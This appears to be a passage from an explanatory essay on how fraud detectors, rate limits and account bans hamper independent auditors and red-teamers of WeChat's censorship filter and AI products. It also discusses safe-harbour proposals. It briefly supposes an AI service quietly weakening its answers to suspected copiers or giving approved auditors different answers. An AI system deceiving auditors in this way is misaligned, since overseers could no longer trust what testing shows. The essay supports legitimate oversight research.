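Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if searchers are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to searchers. The detector catches 90% of the searchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other accounts | 1,000 | 998,980 | 999,980 |
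| All accounts | 1,018 | 998,982 | 1,000,000 |

Only one alert in 57 is correct. An operator that closed every flagged account would lose about 1,000 innocent customers to stop 18 searchers. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 56,000.

The result is very different when the target is common. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* describes a system that WeChat has run daily on new accounts. It flagged about 400,000 of every million, and more than 96% of those flagged were fake. If the figure were exactly 96%, the system would wrongly flag 16,000 genuine accounts per million new accounts, or at least 2.6% of the genuine ones. That is at least 26 times the false alarm rate in the example, but nearly all the alerts are correct because so many new accounts are fake.

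An operator can reduce false alarms with a second check, such as whether flagged accounts share a payment method. If this check confirmed 90% of the real searchers and cleared 99% of the others, about 16 searchers and 10 innocent accounts would remain flagged. The calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are independent. Both checks could wrongly flag a university laboratory whose members share a payment card and run the same tests.

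Interpreting a false alarm rate also requires knowing what the detector counts. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 0.1% of pictures rather than accounts. A harmless customer who sent the 50,000 pictures the researchers used to set the threshold would trigger about 50 alarms, and the first could be enough to close the account. Chen and colleagues note that a real service might need a lower rate.

### Rate limits and bans on WeChat

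Operators can also slow a search without recognising it. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020) report in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies* that WeChat permanently banned their accounts when they tested news articles about the 2017 Communist Party Congress too fast. They found that an average of 230 articles a day, or one every six minutes, was slow enough to avoid a ban.

Slow testing is a particular problem when the blocklist changes. The researchers found 531 blocked combinations related to the Congress, and about a year later 75.7% of them no longer triggered the filter. They retested known combinations daily during the main part of the study to track changes. They missed some days of later retesting between April and July 2018 because they had trouble accessing WeChat.

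Replacing a banned account was also expensive. From late 2017, each new WeChat account needed its own verified phone number, according to KrASIA's *WeChat tests multiple account registration for users*. Lantern's machine-written summary of Xiong and Knockel's paper lists registration costs as the main limit on the study's size.

Their splitting method therefore needed fewer accounts as well as fewer messages. If WeChat banned each account after 5,000 messages (an invented figure), isolating one combination in each of their 5,521 articles would take about 40 phone numbers, compared with 380 for the earlier algorithm.

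Rate limits hinder broad searches far more than narrow ones. At one query every 30 seconds, the 28 tests needed to isolate two words in a 1,024-character message take 14 minutes. One run of abstractive red-teaming uses 102,400 queries and would take 36 days. An auditor who wants to measure how often a product fails may therefore lose more time to the limit than an attacker who needs only one working input.

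Detection can also distort an audit without ending it. Ruan and colleagues couldn't rule out that WeChat censored their test accounts differently from other accounts. An AI company that weakened its answers to users it suspected of copying its model could mislead auditors in the same way.

### The cost to auditors

Anthropic lists the signs of copying as "massive volume concentrated in a few areas", repetitive structures and content that is valuable for training. The first two also describe many audits. For example, researchers testing four image editors sent the same nine instructions with each of 660 pictures. Such repetition is good experimental practice because it shows which change in the input caused a change in the result.

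Identity checks can also affect researchers more than most customers, because genuine auditors may use the same routes as people setting up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited these routes most often.

A company can also suspend a researcher deliberately. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend people who report flaws. It summarises a 2024 paper that assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. In a talk on the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said researchers feared losing their accounts, which had already happened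 at many companies, and some also worried about their chances of being hired there.

### Access, safe harbours and rewards

One remedy is a researcher access programme, in which the company approves certain people to run tests. It can exempt their accounts from its detectors, which could solve the problem of false alarms. But the company also chooses who takes part and knows which accounts to watch. It could give those accounts different answers from the ones ordinary users receive, so an auditor would still need to repeat some tests from an ordinary account. The programme also requires a willing operator, which Tencent presumably would not have been.

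Under the 2024 proposal, companies would instead offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. The version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, would protect research even if it exposed the company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. A company could also promise not to sue researchers, but an automated system could still close their accounts, so they would also need a quick way to get them back.

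Companies can also pay people who report flaws, as many already do for software bugs. The payments help cover the cost of queries and accounts, but only if the company agrees that the finding is a flaw. It might pay for a report of a way past its filter but not for a list of the political subjects its chatbot refuses to discuss.

In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared standard that authorises good-faith testing and gives researchers legal protection. It extends HackerOne's 2022 framework for ordinary security research, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). Companies can choose whether to adopt the safe harbour, so researchers still have to check whether the company they want to test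 has done so.

HackerOne gave legal uncertainty as its reason for the launch. The US Copyright Office has acknowledged the gap in protection for AI research but did not grant an exemption, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Researchers may still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Existing exceptions to the copyright rule cover security research, so someone who breaks a digital lock to study bias or censorship may have less protection than someone looking for a security hole.
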